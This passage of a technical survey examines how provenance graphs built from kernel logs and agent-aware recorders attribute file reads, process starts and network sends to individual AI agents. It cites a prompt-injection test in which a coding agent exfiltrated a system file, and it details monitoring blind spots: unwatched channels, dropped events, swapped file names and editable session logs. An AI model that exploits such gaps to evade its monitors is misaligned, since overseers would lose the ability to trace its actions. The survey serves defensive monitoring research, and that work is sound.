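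The main test of Alastor was an attack on Hello, Retail!, a demonstration shop with 13 functions. The attacker's first request made the card-authorisation function download a script. A second request, sent quickly enough to reach the same warm container, ran the script and copied the credit-card database. Alastor's graph linked the two requests through the script file. Epsagon, a commercial tracing tool, drew the same diagram for normal and malicious requests. Its metadata showed that the platform had reused the container and that the function had taken 116 milliseconds instead of 2, but did not connect the download to the theft.

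Alastor added 13.74% on average to the shop's response times and 6.22% to those of a second application. It added the most, 99.8%, to a text-analysis function that made many system calls on a large block of text. The graph of a normal purchase had 69 nodes and 80 edges, and the graph of the two-request attack had 76 nodes and 117 edges. These results show that the method can work with tolerable overhead, but Datta and colleagues planted the vulnerabilities themselves and tested only a few attacks, so the results don't establish how often it would miss a connection in practice.

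The comparison with agents is closest for hosted containers. An agent that sends back a container ID is deliberately reusing a warm container, and the provider could record what happens inside much as Alastor does. The agent's user could not do this, because Alastor requires a collector in every container and access to the gateway's log. In the three-fragment example, the provider, the workflow service and the two local machines may belong to three different organisations.

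The comparison is weaker for the agent itself. Datta and colleagues argue that serverless functions need no further division because each run is short and triggered by a single request, so few false dependencies arise. This may be optimistic even for serverless systems, since *ERINYES* (Xi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) still lists dependency explosion among the problems of current investigation methods. An agent may make hundreds of requests, each with its own ID, and any of them can influence all the later ones through the conversation. Alastor's request IDs would divide that agent into hundreds of pieces. Its graph would link two pieces if they touched the same file or if one request led to the other, but it has no node for the conversation that connects them all.

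## Which lineage facts survive the mismatch?

One form of mismatch adds false connections to the kernel graph and the other removes real ones, so a different kind of conclusion remains valid under each.

### Merging keeps every real path

A more detailed graph than the kernel's would replace process 4100 with one node for each execution unit (the part of the process's work done for one agent) and one node for the program's own housekeeping. Each read, write or process start would connect to the unit that caused it, and extra edges would represent the messages that units pass to each other in memory. Merging each process's nodes into one would give the kernel graph.

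A path, in the sense that follows from Li and colleagues' definition of dependency, is a chain of edges with increasing times. Every path in the detailed graph survives the merge:

1. Take a path n₀ → n₁ → … → nₖ whose edges have times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₖ.
2. Replace each unit on the path with its process, and leave files and sockets as they are.
3. An edge between two units of the same process now begins and ends at one node. Delete it. The edges on either side still meet at that node.
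4. The kernel recorded every remaining edge, and the times still increase, so these edges form a path in the kernel graph.

If the kernel graph has no path from a file to a network address, no agent in any process carried data from that file to that address.

The reverse does not hold. The kernel graph contains a false path from `notes.md` to the remote address, but the detailed graph has no such path because one edge ends at B and the next begins at A. The kernel graph also can't rule out influence between agents that share a process, such as A and B, because step 3 removes every path that stays inside process 4100.

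Database researchers had already studied this kind of merging for a different reason. A scientific workflow passes data through many small modules, and its full history can be too long to read. *Querying and Managing Provenance through User Views in Scientific workflow* (Biton, Davidson and colleagues, 2008) formalised the "user view", which groups modules so that a scientist sees only the level of detail they want. *Optimizing User Views for Workflows* (Biton, Davidson and colleagues, 2009) defines a view as a mapping from modules to groups. One group links to another exactly when a module in the first links to a module in the second. The paper calls a view complete if it removes no dependencies between the modules that matter to the user, and sound if it adds none.

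Grouping typically preserves completeness but not soundness, according to *Automatic vs Manual Provenance Abstractions* (Alper, Belhajjame and Goble, 2016). The paper's example is a text-mining workflow in which one group of modules takes a list of sentences and outputs, among other things, an intermediate result that does not depend on that list. Once the group appears as a single module, the result seems to depend on the list.

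In these terms, a kernel graph with nothing missing is a complete but unsound view of the agents. Biton and colleagues also require each group to contain at most one module that matters to the user. Process 4100 violates this requirement if both A and B matter.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting and resolving unsound workflow views for correct provenance analysis*, find unsound views and repair them by splitting groups with as few changes as possible. *Labeling Workflow Views with Fine-Grained Dependencies* (2012) argues instead for keeping the group and listing which of its inputs affect which outputs. For process 4100, that list would have four yes-or-no entries. Both methods start from the full workflow, but an investigator with a kernel log has only the merged graph, so they can't tell which processes are unsound groups or where to split them.

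Merging can also create loops. If A writes `draft.md` at t6 and B reads it at t7, the kernel graph has an edge from process 4100 to the file and another one back. *ProvAbs* (2014), a paper on grouping nodes in provenance graphs, warns that new loops imply constraints on the order of events that the original graph did not contain. The times on the kernel's edges prevent this error, because what B learned at t7 can't have affected what A wrote at t6. Dropping the times to shrink the graph keeps all the real paths but adds more false ones.

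In *Zoom\*UserViews* (Biton, Cohen-Boulakia and Davidson, 2007), a user view hides data that passes only between modules of one group. The kernel graph does record `draft.md`, so an investigator can at least see that agents in process 4100 may have communicated through a file.

### When "no path" can be trusted

If the kernel graph has no path from `payroll.csv` to process 4100, then neither A nor B sent payroll data from that process. The investigator can conclude this without a list of agents, because the result covers every agent that ever ran there. But the conclusion requires a record of every channel through which data can enter the process, and an account of what happened before recording began.

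The recorder in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this kind of merging. It marks the processes of monitored agents, and the marker spreads in four ways. A child process inherits it, a file gets it when a marked process writes to it, and a process gets it by reading a marked file. When a marked child exits, its parent also gets the marker, whether or not the parent used the child's output. All threads of a process share one marker, so the recorder cannot distinguish A from B.

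Cui and colleagues designed a test chain in advance, in which an agent's script wrote a temporary file, another command renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Both versions of the recorder reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two machines. The researchers don't report how many markers spread too far, so the test is evidence that the recorder keeps a real path, but not of how many false paths it adds.

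The absence of a mark on a process rules out only transfers through channels that the recorder watches. Cui and colleagues list several channels that it does not watch, including pipes, sockets, shared memory, files that a program maps into its own memory, and `io_uring`, a Linux interface for submitting file operations in batches. If process 4100 obtained payroll data through one of these, it would stay unmarked.

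Recorders also lose events on channels they do watch. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, ran five open-source recorders while a machine handled 50,000 web connections, wrote 50,000 files or started a small program 50,000 times. They compared the number of recorded events with the known total. The four recorders that build provenance graphs lost 90 to 100% of events in most tests. One of them, SPADE, which takes its events from Linux Audit, lost 91 to 99%. The fifth recorder, eAudit, lost none, but it produces a stream of events rather than a graph.

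These loads were heavy, and the recorders ran with their default settings, so losses on an ordinary day may be much smaller. But a single lost read can make a "no path" result wrong. None of the systems that Houssel and colleagues reviewed checks whether the events it monitors are enough for a complete graph.

A hostile program can also falsify an entry. Some recorders read a file name from the program's memory when a system call begins, and the program can change the name before the kernel uses it. The log then contains the name of a harmless file, although the process opened the payroll file. Houssel and colleagues count 96 system calls in Linux 6.14 that take a pointer to a file name or file handle in the program's memory. Recorders that attach to the kernel's later security checks resist this trick, because the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments by then.

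Even a perfect recorder misses whatever happened before it started. Process 4100 may have read the payroll file before recording began, or inherited its contents in memory from a parent that had read it. `notes.md` may contain salaries that someone pasted in last month. Agent-Warden has this problem after every reboot, because a reboot erases the file markers it keeps in kernel memory but leaves the files on disk. An investigator can avoid missing these sources by treating everything with an unrecorded past as a possible source of payroll data, but this produces more false paths.

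For agents, model calls are probably the hardest channel to rule out. Suppose another process sent payroll data to the same provider earlier. If the graph has one node for the provider's address, a path leads from the payroll file to process 4100. Removing that path requires assuming that the provider keeps requests apart, which is reasonable for plain model calls but not for a hosted container that several agents can reuse. A "no path" result is therefore most useful for data that few processes ever touched.

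### Missing edges reverse the inference

If the record lacks some of an agent's edges, the remaining paths are still as reliable as before, because removing edges from a graph cannot create a path. If each process on a path worked for one agent, the path shows a possible flow through those agents. The absence of a path does not rule out a flow, as with the sales report and `orders.csv` in the three-fragment example.

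Both forms of mismatch can occur in one run. Suppose A and B share process 4100, and A uses an unlogged tool server on another machine. B reads `notes.md`. A then sends the server a request, the server looks up a salary in `payroll.csv` and returns it, and A writes the figure to `budget.md`. The local graph has a path from `notes.md` to the server, but this path is false because B read the notes and A sent the request. The graph has no path from `payroll.csv` to `budget.md`, although the salary went from one file to the other. Without more information, neither the presence nor the absence of a path here shows whether data flowed.

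An investigator who knows where the record is incomplete can treat the server as a single node and assume that everything it had access to may have influenced everything it sent. `payroll.csv` then becomes a possible source of `budget.md`, along with every other file on the server. This replaces missing edges with extra ones, so the absence of a path is again evidence that one file did not influence another, but a path is even weaker evidence of influence than before.

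The method fails for gaps that nobody knows about, such as events that the recorder dropped, so it helps if the record lists its gaps. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for agents with a completeness check that identifies which kinds of evidence an explanation requires and which are missing. The check covers only the runtime's own records, not the whole machine. Wong and Chen similarly require their graphs to show remote execution and sampling gaps as limitations, never as evidence that nothing happened.

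### Why better analysis cannot undo the merge

If the two agents in the process 4100 example swapped reads, the kernel record would be identical, but the answer to whose data left the machine would change. Any method that uses only this record, whether a graph algorithm or a language model, must give the same answer for both runs, so it is wrong about at least one. The method could still be right most of the time if one run were much more common in practice, but the record would not show when it was wrong.

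The same reasoning gives a test for any lineage fact. The fact survives if it is true in every run that would have left the same record, or false in every such run. Otherwise, you can't tell from the record alone whether it is true.

For process 4100, there are 16 ways to assign the four events to two agents. If the agents exchange nothing, `customers.csv` can have influenced what went to the remote address only when the same agent read the file and started the child. This holds in 8 of the 16 assignments, and the count is the same for each of the other three dependencies. With k agents, the share is 1/k. This share is not a probability, because the log contains no evidence that all assignments are equally likely. But in all 16 assignments, some agent in process 4100 read `customers.csv`, and if the record is complete, none read `payroll.csv`.

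Suppose that some outside method sorted the four events into the right two groups, with the customer file and the child process in one and the notes and the summary in the other. That would settle all four dependencies but not which group was A's, because exchanging the agents' names leaves the groups unchanged. Two of the 16 assignments would remain, or k! assignments with k agents that each caused at least one event. Dividing a process into units can therefore recover the dependencies without identifying which agent caused each event.

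The swap argument applies only if both runs could have happened. If A had no permission to read the notes, or if B started after the first read, the investigator can rule out the alternative run.

### Candidate sets and rosters

A roster is one useful source of facts that shrink an event's candidate set, the agents that could be responsible for it. It lists the agents in each process and when each one started and ended. Suppose process 4100 hosted 40 agents during a day, and three were running when it opened `customers.csv`. The roster cuts the candidate set from 40 to three, but it doesn't show which of the three was responsible.

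A roster does much better when agents take turns. Each event then falls within one agent's interval, so every candidate set has a single member. If the agents also exchange nothing, the investigator can remove all the false dependencies between earlier and later agents.

The roster has to cover the time when an agent caused the event, which may be well before the event itself. Process 4177 connects to the remote address at t5, but the candidate agents are those that were running at t4, when process 4100 started process 4177. Otherwise, the actions of a shell that outlives its sub-agent would be attributed to whichever agents were still running. A shell that takes commands from several agents is harder to attribute, since its later commands may come from agents that did not exist when it started. The roster also needs an entry for the host program, which may read settings and write logs without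 acting for any agent.

Rosters are less useful for tracing influence, because an agent can affect actions taken after it finishes. If B sent A a message and then finished before t4, B cannot have started process 4177, but something B read could have affected what A told the process to do.

A sole candidate may be the wrong one if the list of candidates was incomplete. Wong and Chen's tool, ExecWeave, has this problem in the opposite direction, when it looks for the process that carried out an agent's command. It searches a limited period for processes with a matching program and command line, links the command to a process if exactly one matches, and abstains if several do. In their tests, it abstained correctly when it had observed several candidates, but when evidence was missing, it could be left with one candidate only because the record lacked the others. Wong and Chen call this false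 uniqueness. A roster that omitted a sub-agent would cause the same error.

When a remote service such as an unlogged tool server performs an action, an investigator may be unable to list every agent it could have been working for, because some of those agents may not appear on any local roster.

### The five kinds of lineage fact

In the table below, the column for shared processes assumes that the kernel recorded everything and that a roster exists. The column for spread-out agents assumes that each local process serves only one agent and that no identifier links the agent's pieces. If both forms of mismatch occur, a conclusion is safe only if both columns support it.

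| Lineage fact | Many agents in one process | One agent across several processes |
|---|---|---|
| Who started what | Survives between processes, because a process start has the same parent whichever agent asked for it. The agent behind the start survives as a candidate set. | Survives for starts on a recorded machine. Lost for processes on a provider's machine, because the local log has no entry for them. |
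| Who acted | Survives as a candidate set, because any agent on the roster at the time could have caused the event. | Survives for a process known to be the agent's and for its recorded descendants. Lost for remote services and resumed processes, because no parent link leads from them to the agent. |
| What could have influenced what | "No influence" survives, because merging keeps every real path. A path survives only as a candidate, because it may join one agent's input to another's output. | A recorded path survives, because missing edges cannot create one. "No influence" is lost, because the connecting edges may be elsewhere. |
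| Who delegated to whom | Lost, because delegation in memory causes no kernel event. A roster gives the possible pairs but not whether any delegation took place. | Lost, because a connection or a process start shows contact but not that one agent gave another a task. |
| Which records belong to the same agent | Survives as a candidate set, because each agent's records are among those of its process but many groupings fit. | Survives within one recorded process tree. Lost between trees, because nothing in the kernel record links the pieces. |

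## How did earlier systems divide one process into smaller units?

Security researchers have been dividing browsers, servers and other long-running processes into execution units for more than a decade. In 2013, Lee, Zhang and Xu's *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* presented BEEP, which does this without the program's source code. Long-running programs mostly wait for an event, handle it and wait again. The researchers examined 94 such programs on Linux, 51 servers and 43 programs with a user interface, and found an event-handling loop in every one. BEEP treats each pass through such a loop as a unit, so an output depends only on inputs to the same unit or to other units that passed data to it.

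### How BEEP finds the units

1. **Find the loops.** An analyst runs the program a few times on ordinary work while a tool records every loop and system call. BEEP keeps the loops that read input or produce output and that are either outermost or directly inside an outermost loop. Firefox 11 had 25,564 loops, of which BEEP kept nine.
2. **Find the memory links.** One request can pass through several units. In the Apache web server, one thread accepts a connection and puts it in a queue in memory, and another thread takes it out. The kernel doesn't record this, so BEEP looks for the instructions that write and read the queued object.
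3. **Rewrite the program.** BEEP inserts an extra system call at the start of each unit and at each linking memory access. It uses `kill`, which normally sends a signal to a process, with special arguments. Linux Audit then logs these calls along with all the others.
4. **Analyse the log.** BEEP works backwards from a suspicious event. It adds a unit to the graph if the unit affected a relevant file, socket or process, or wrote memory that a relevant unit later read.

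The second step is the hardest because programs share a lot of memory for housekeeping. For example, Apache's worker threads all update one log buffer, and following that buffer would connect unrelated requests. BEEP therefore ignores an instruction that accesses the same object in several passes of a loop, and keeps one that accesses a new object each time. In Firefox, this rule and the removal of duplicates reduced 671 candidate instructions to two.

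### What BEEP achieved

Lee and colleagues tested BEEP on a staged phishing attack. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites in Firefox and received 14 emails in Pine, a mail program. One email linked to a malicious page, from which the user downloaded and ran a Trojan. Tracing the Trojan back through the ordinary audit log produced a graph with 354 edges and 251 channels, including network connections. BEEP's graph had 23 edges and six channels, and it identified both the email and the website.

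Simpler methods fail in the same case. Attributing the saved file to the connection closest in time to the write would wrongly identify a connection to Google, because Firefox queues file writes and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the write. Treating each thread as a unit also fails, because different threads loaded the page and saved the file, and programs like Firefox reuse threads for unrelated requests. An older system that split a process at every network read reduced the graph to 145 edges, but it also cut the path to the phishing email.

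The researchers traced 100 randomly chosen files from a day of ordinary use on another machine. BEEP reduced the average graph from 786 edges to 67. It made logs 12.28% larger on average, and 37.1% larger for Firefox. It slowed programs by less than 1.4%, but that figure excludes the slowdown from Linux Audit, which BEEP needs. Ma, Zhang and Xu, in *ProTracer* (2016), measured that slowdown at up to 43% under heavy load.

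ProTracer keeps BEEP's units but replaces Linux Audit with a faster recorder. Each unit has a list of the sources it has read, and ProTracer logs an entry only when the unit changes something outside itself, such as by writing a file or sending data. In simulated daily use, the average log fell from about 1 GB to 13 MB. Servers ran less than 7% slower than with no logging.

If BEEP misses a loop, several units merge and false dependencies return, and it can cut a real path if it misses a memory link. Lee and colleagues repeated the training on five programs with much smaller sets of test cases and still found the loops and links they needed. Later researchers, however, had not used Firefox's Back button during training, and BEEP's graph broke at a page where the user had gone back repeatedly.

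### Marking the task in the source code

Those researchers, Ma, Zhai and colleagues, in *MPI* (2017), also objected that loop passes are often too small to be useful units. Transmission, a file-sharing program, wakes once a second, so a single download can take thousands of passes. Their system, MPI, instead asks developers to mark the data structure that represents a task, such as a browser tab. The design copies the Linux kernel, which keeps a record for each process and a variable, `current`, that points to the running one. There are four kinds of annotation:

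- An **indicator** is a variable whose change may mean that the program has switched tasks. In the text editor Vim, it is the pointer to the file being edited.
- An **identifier** distinguishes one task from another. In Vim, it is the file's full path.
- A **channel** is memory through which data passes between tasks, such as Vim's internal clipboard.
- A **delegator** is a piece of work that one thread hands to another. It inherits the identity of the task that created it, and the receiving thread works under that identity.

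MPI's compiler tool then finds the places in the code where it needs to track these variables. In Firefox, 36 annotations in 8 million lines of code led to 6,867 such places. Just before the program makes a system call, MPI checks whether the task has changed since the last logged switch, and adds a log entry only if it has.

Most programs ran less than 1% slower with MPI. Its additions to the Linux Audit log were also smaller than BEEP's:

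| Program | Task | Extra log with BEEP | Extra log with MPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | tab | 42.16% | 18.20% |
| Apache | connection | 15.38% | 5.37% |
| Transmission | downloaded file | 18.41% | 0.12% |
| Vim | edited file | 2.23% | 0.13% |

In a staged leak from a file server, BEEP's graph had 962 nodes, while MPI's had 224 with one unit per connection and 78 with one unit per user. Grouping by user gave the smallest graph but can falsely link a person's separate sessions, because MPI treats all events in a unit as related. A second case, in which a game design was leaked, is better evidence of accuracy. MPI's graph showed the path to the leak in 152 nodes, while BEEP's 1,832-node graph lacked it because the training had missed some editing actions.

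### An agent identifier as the task variable

For agents, the task variable would be the agent instance. MPI's tools work on compiled languages such as C and C++, so the following sketch only borrows the notation for a Python framework:

```
@identifier=instance_id, indicator=1
class AgentInstance:
    instance_id        # unique to this running agent
    history            # its conversation

@indicator=1
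current_agent          # the instance whose code is running now

@delegator
class Job              # work queued for the event loop or a thread pool

@delegator.indicator
job_queue.size         # changes when a thread takes a job

@channel=1, data=envelope.message
message_queue          # messages between agents
```

With these annotations, the log for process 4100 would gain three entries, again leaving out the model traffic:

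```
[unit: agent A]
customers.csv  --read,    t1-->  process 4100
[unit: agent B]
notes.md       --read,    t2-->  process 4100
process 4100   --write,   t3-->  summary.txt
[unit: agent A]
process 4100   --start,   t4-->  process 4177
process 4177   --connect, t5-->  remote address
```

The write at t3 needs no entry of its own because B also caused the event before it. Both false dependencies disappear, and each of the four candidate sets shrinks to one agent. BEEP's units could remove the false dependencies but could not narrow the candidate sets to one agent, because they have numbers but no agent names.

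The framework would also have to clear `current_agent` whenever an agent pauses. Otherwise, the event loop's own system calls, such as its checks for new data, would appear in the log under whichever agent ran last.

MPI allows several kinds of task at once, so a developer could add the tool-call ID as a second identifier to match each process start to the request that caused it.

Finding the right variables takes some knowledge of the code. *autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022) automates part of the search. It compares a run in which the user performs an action once, such as editing a file, with a run in which the user performs it on two files. It then looks for variables that change in the functions that behaved differently between the two runs. For agents, the natural comparison would be between a run with one agent and a run with two.

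Across 12 programs, autoMPI found every indicator the researchers had identified by hand, and on average 72.5% of its suggestions were correct. It usually took seconds, but on Vim it took more than two hours, and only three of its 35 suggestions were correct. Developers still have to find the delegators themselves, and a framework that queues work for many agents depends heavily on delegators.

### Using the logs that programs already write

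Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, in *OmegaLog* (2020), avoided changing the program at all. Many programs already log messages such as "accepted connection" and "closed connection", which mark where a task begins and ends. OmegaLog uses them as follows:

1. Before the program runs, OmegaLog analyses its binary to extract the message templates and the orders in which the messages can appear.
2. While the program runs, a kernel module intercepts each log message and adds the process ID, thread ID and time.
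3. During an investigation, OmegaLog matches the messages to the templates, divides the system calls into units at the right messages, and attaches the text to the graph.

The researchers surveyed 79 long-running programs and found useful messages inside the event loops of 64, though often only at the more detailed logging levels. Of the 17 programs with graphical interfaces, 12 lacked such messages. OmegaLog recovered at least 91% of the message templates in 14 of the 18 programs tested, but only 31% in the download tool wget. It slowed programs by 4% on average, in addition to the slowdown from application logging and Linux Audit.

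In one staged attack, an online shop received tens of thousands of requests a day, and one of them made the database reveal passwords. The database's log contained the malicious query. OmegaLog traced the query back through the web server to the attacker's network address, which was not possible with the application logs or the kernel graph alone.

### Do the assumptions hold for agents?

All these measurements come from browsers, servers, editors and similar programs, so they don't show how well the methods would work on agents. That depends on whether an agent framework fits each method's assumptions. For a framework in which many agents share an event loop, they hold up as follows:

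| Assumption | Needed by | In an asynchronous agent framework |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through a loop belongs to one task | BEEP, ProTracer | Fails when agents take turns on one thread |
| Tasks pass data on in new memory objects | BEEP, ProTracer | Holds for queued messages, but probably not for conversation histories or shared notes |
| A variable identifies the current task | MPI, autoMPI | Holds if the framework updates it whenever an agent pauses or resumes |
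| The annotations cover every memory channel between tasks | MPI, autoMPI | Depends on the developers |
| Log messages separate one task's system calls from another's | OmegaLog | Fails when tasks overlap on one thread |

Using a pass through an agent's control loop as the unit causes problems when two agents share a thread, although each pass corresponds to one model turn. This is true even of a simple loop, which has at most one step active at a time. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) reports that 42 of 70 open-source agent projects use such a loop. The paper also discusses designs that use a graph of steps, which can run several steps at once.

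Suppose A and B run the same control-loop code, and each does all its work in one turn. BEEP logs the start of each pass through the loop and treats everything until the next start as part of that pass. A's pass starts first and reads `customers.csv`. B's pass starts while A is waiting for its model, so BEEP assigns all later events to B's unit, including A's launch of process 4177. The graph correctly links `notes.md` to `summary.txt`, but it also falsely links `notes.md` to the remote address and loses the real path from `customers.csv` to that address. The undivided process graph at least contained both real paths.

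Using the event loop's passes as units would not help, because an agent's turn can pause at each `await` and resume in a later pass. BEEP also may not find either loop in a Python framework, because it analyses machine code, which here belongs mostly to the Python interpreter.

Memory is also a problem, because an agent's turns are linked through its conversation. If the program keeps that conversation in one object, BEEP's rule would probably discard it as housekeeping, as it does Apache's log buffer. An agent could then read a file in its second turn and send the contents out in its ninth, and the graph would have no path from the read to the send. If BEEP did keep the conversation as a link, the graph would show only that every input could have influenced every later output, which the timestamps already show.

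BEEP handles messages between agents better, because AutoGen's message envelopes pass through a queue much as connections do in Apache. A notebook that several agents read and update is more like the log buffer, so BEEP would probably ignore it even though agents pass information through it.

MPI avoids the problem with turns because it can treat the whole agent as one unit. It also handles interleaving, since the identifier changes when the framework switches agents, and delegators carry the identifier into thread pools. But a shared notebook needs a channel annotation, and without one the graph can lose a real path between two agents. MPI also allows only one current task of each kind per thread, so it cannot correctly label a single write that saves several agents' results.

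Hassan and colleagues acknowledge OmegaLog's weakness, which is that it requires synchronous input and output, so a thread must wait for each operation to finish before doing anything else. If agents A and B each log a message only at the end of a turn, the system calls before that message may belong to either agent, and the thread ID can't distinguish them because both agents have the same one.

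Some recent work on agents records similar links, but gets them from the agent runtime instead of analyzing the process. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) links each write of a named piece of shared state to later reads of it. BEEP infers such links from memory accesses, which is unnecessary here because the runtime logs both the write and the read. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes graphs that connect instructions, tool calls and memory operations in a similar way.

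*GRADE* (2026) labels each dependency as observed by the system, disclosed by the application or assumed by someone. In a graph that combines kernel events with MPI-style annotations, these labels would let an investigator see which paths depend on the application's disclosures and which depend on an assumption about where one agent's work ended.

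## How much can be recovered without the application's help?

Swapping the files that the two agents in process 4100 read doesn't change the kernel graph, but it changes their model traffic. In the original run, agent A's request to its model contains customer data, and after the swap it contains the notes. An observer who could read those requests would know which run took place.

Programs encrypt these requests before the kernel sees them, but most leave the encryption to a library such as OpenSSL. They pass outgoing text to the library's `SSL_write` function and get decrypted replies from `SSL_read`. The Linux mechanism eBPF lets an administrator attach small programs to functions like these, and to kernel events, without changing the application. The kernel checks each attached program for safety before running it.

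### Matching by time and text

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a recorder that captures both model traffic and kernel events. It connects a model's reply to the events that follow using three signals:

- Process descent. AgentSight follows process starts from the agent's own process and ignores everything outside that family of processes.
- Time. An event may belong to a reply if it comes shortly afterwards, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
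- Text. A file name, web address or command in the reply may reappear as an argument of a later system call.

A second language model then reads the combined log and looks for problems. In one test, a coding agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged them as a likely attack. In another test, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments.

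Only the third test involved several agents. Six Claude Code sub-agents worked on one code repository, and AgentSight's log, which contained 3,153 events after matching, showed agents waiting for one another because of locked files. Zheng and colleagues don't report whether the six shared a process or how often AgentSight linked an event to the right agent. They don't report attribution accuracy for the other tests either, although attribution was easier there because everything in the process family belonged to one agent.

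Time becomes a weaker signal as the number of agents grows. Suppose k agents share a process, and each gets r replies per second at random moments. When one agent acts on its reply, another agent's reply may also have arrived within the preceding window of w seconds:

```
chance of a rival reply  =  1 − e^(−(k − 1)rw)
```

If six agents each get a reply every ten seconds, the chance that at least one other agent's reply falls within the same window is about 5% for a 100-millisecond window and 22% for a 500-millisecond window. For 40 agents, it is 32% and 86%. A shorter window includes fewer replies from other agents but misses slower actions. Matching the text of replies to actions can often identify the right agent, though probably not when several agents run the same test command on the same code. Zheng and colleagues don't explain whether timing or text takes precedence when the two point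 to different agents.

AgentSight's 2026 releases can also read the session files that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI save to disk, according to *AgentSight*, the guide from eunomia-bpf, the open-source group that maintains the tool. Reading these files lets parts of the tool run on Windows and macOS without eBPF. It also covers programs such as the code editor Cursor, whose traffic AgentSight can't usefully capture. But session files are the application's own records, and the group warns in the same guide that such logs can be incomplete, disabled or modified.

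To use a session file, AgentSight has to find the process that the session ran in. The source code of eunomia-bpf's *agent-session 0.3.3* (2026), the component that does this, pairs each family of processes with at most one session. It then assigns every PID in the family to that session. Each match has a confidence value that depends on the evidence:

| Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| An eBPF probe saw the process use the session file | 0.95 |
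| The process has the session file open | 0.90 |
| An earlier match for the same process still holds | 0.70 |
| The working directory is the same and the times fit | 0.55 |

These values are constants in the code, not measured success rates. If A and B each had a session file, the matcher would pair process 4100 with the first fitting session in its list. All of the process's events, including B's, could then go to A with a confidence of 0.95. The documentation for a later release, AgentSight's *agent-session 0.5.8*, still describes looking up a session by PID.

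### Linking a command only when one process fits

Wong and Chen designed ExecWeave to avoid guessing between rivals. It isn't purely an outside observer, because it usually learns from the agent framework which agent requested which command. It then has to work out which process carried out the command. For a command s, the rule is:

```
K(s) = observed processes that fit s within its time window

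link s to process r    if K(s) = {r}
make no link           otherwise
```

A process fits if its program name, the start of its command line or its full list of arguments matches the command. The matching window opens when the agent requests the command and closes after three seconds, or earlier if the tool call reports a result or the log contains another command request. ExecWeave gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95 but never uses the score to choose between candidates. The graph marks the link as inferred and non-causal.

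Wong and Chen also tried two other rules in the tests that exposed false uniqueness, where the only recorded match was not the true process. A version that always chose the nearest process made false links when several processes fit, whereas ExecWeave made none. A much simpler rule compared only program paths and did as well as the full rule. The tests therefore support refusing to guess when several processes fit, but they do not show that the more elaborate matching helps.

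Missing processes are a practical problem for ExecWeave because its portable recorder checks the list of running processes at intervals. Wong and Chen started short-lived child processes and counted how many the recorder noticed:

| Typical life of the child process | Time between checks | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
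| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

A brief command can therefore be missing from the record while a similar command from another agent appears in it. On Linux, ExecWeave can instead use `strace`, a standard tool for tracing system calls, which avoids these gaps for the processes it traces.

In the one run with a real framework, AutoGen agents held a group chat using a small language model on the same machine, with four model requests and four replies. ExecWeave received three references from agents to processes and correctly resolved all three to the AutoGen process. That left three agents attached to one PID, so all three would remain in the candidate set for an event in that process with no other link.

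### Labels that travel with processes and files

AgentSight and ExecWeave both look for a match after the events have happened. A match by process descent or time can fail if an agent writes a file that a later, unrelated process runs. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, attach a label to the agent's work in advance, so that the kernel can pass it along:

1. An eBPF probe watches the encryption library and recognises model requests by keywords. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, the probe creates a numbered label. It attaches the label to the thread that sent the prompt and to the encrypted connection.
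2. A child process inherits its parent's label.
3. A file takes the label of the process that writes to it. A process that later opens or runs the file takes the label from the file.
4. Data sent through a socket passes the sender's label to the process that receives it.

eBPF programs maintain the labels in tables in kernel memory. The labels let AgentLoupe follow an agent's influence after the agent has exited and into processes it never started.

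Without limits, one label could spread across much of the machine. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label with each independent prompt and records a link to the previous one. It also does not replace a newer label with an older one, or with a label from another session. It logs the blocked transfers as links between labels, so an analyst can still follow them.

A label doesn't correspond exactly to an agent instance, because an agent that receives several independent prompts will have several labels. One label can also cover several model calls, since a request that returns a tool result isn't a new prompt.

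Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two cases of delayed influence. In the first, an agent wrote a file that a later, unrelated process ran. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries over five model calls and traced the later process and its network connection back to the agent's session. In the second, the file affected a later agent session, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through it, using 126 entries over five model calls. They do not say how many times they ran each case, and they acknowledge not measuring how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

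Agent-Warden, from Cui and colleagues, uses similar rules for processes and files but doesn't read model traffic. The marker in its formal model has only two values, so it shows that a monitored agent may have influenced something, but not which agent. Agent-Warden is stricter than AgentLoupe about file access, because it passes the marker on only after the kernel confirms that a read or write moved data. AgentLoupe passes a label on when a process merely opens a labelled file.

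Agent-Warden's 120 successful test runs are better evidence of repeatability than AgentLoupe's two cases. The runs covered only one chain of events, though, and the researchers checked each graph by hand against the chain they expected. They also recorded the same workload with Langfuse, a tool that collects traces from instrumented applications, which captured the agent's own activity but not the unrelated process that later read the agent's file.

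### What the recording costs

Zheng and colleagues and Bao and colleagues measured overhead on the same three kinds of task, all with Claude Code. The table gives the average completion times without and with each recorder:

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 → 132.33 s (+3.4%) | 167.14 → 174.70 s (+4.5%) | 167.14 → 174.65 s (+4.5%) |
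| Writing code | 22.54 → 23.64 s (+4.9%) | 100.40 → 102.90 s (+2.5%) | 100.40 → 108.40 s (+8.0%) |
| Compiling a program | 92.40 → 92.72 s (+0.4%) | 23.00 → 23.40 s (+1.7%) | 23.00 → 24.78 s (+7.7%) |

The original test used three runs per task, and the later tests used five. Small differences may be noise, because model response times vary and an agent may take a different number of turns on each run. When Bao and colleagues ran AgentLoupe with label passing switched off, compilation finished 0.03 seconds faster than with no recorder.

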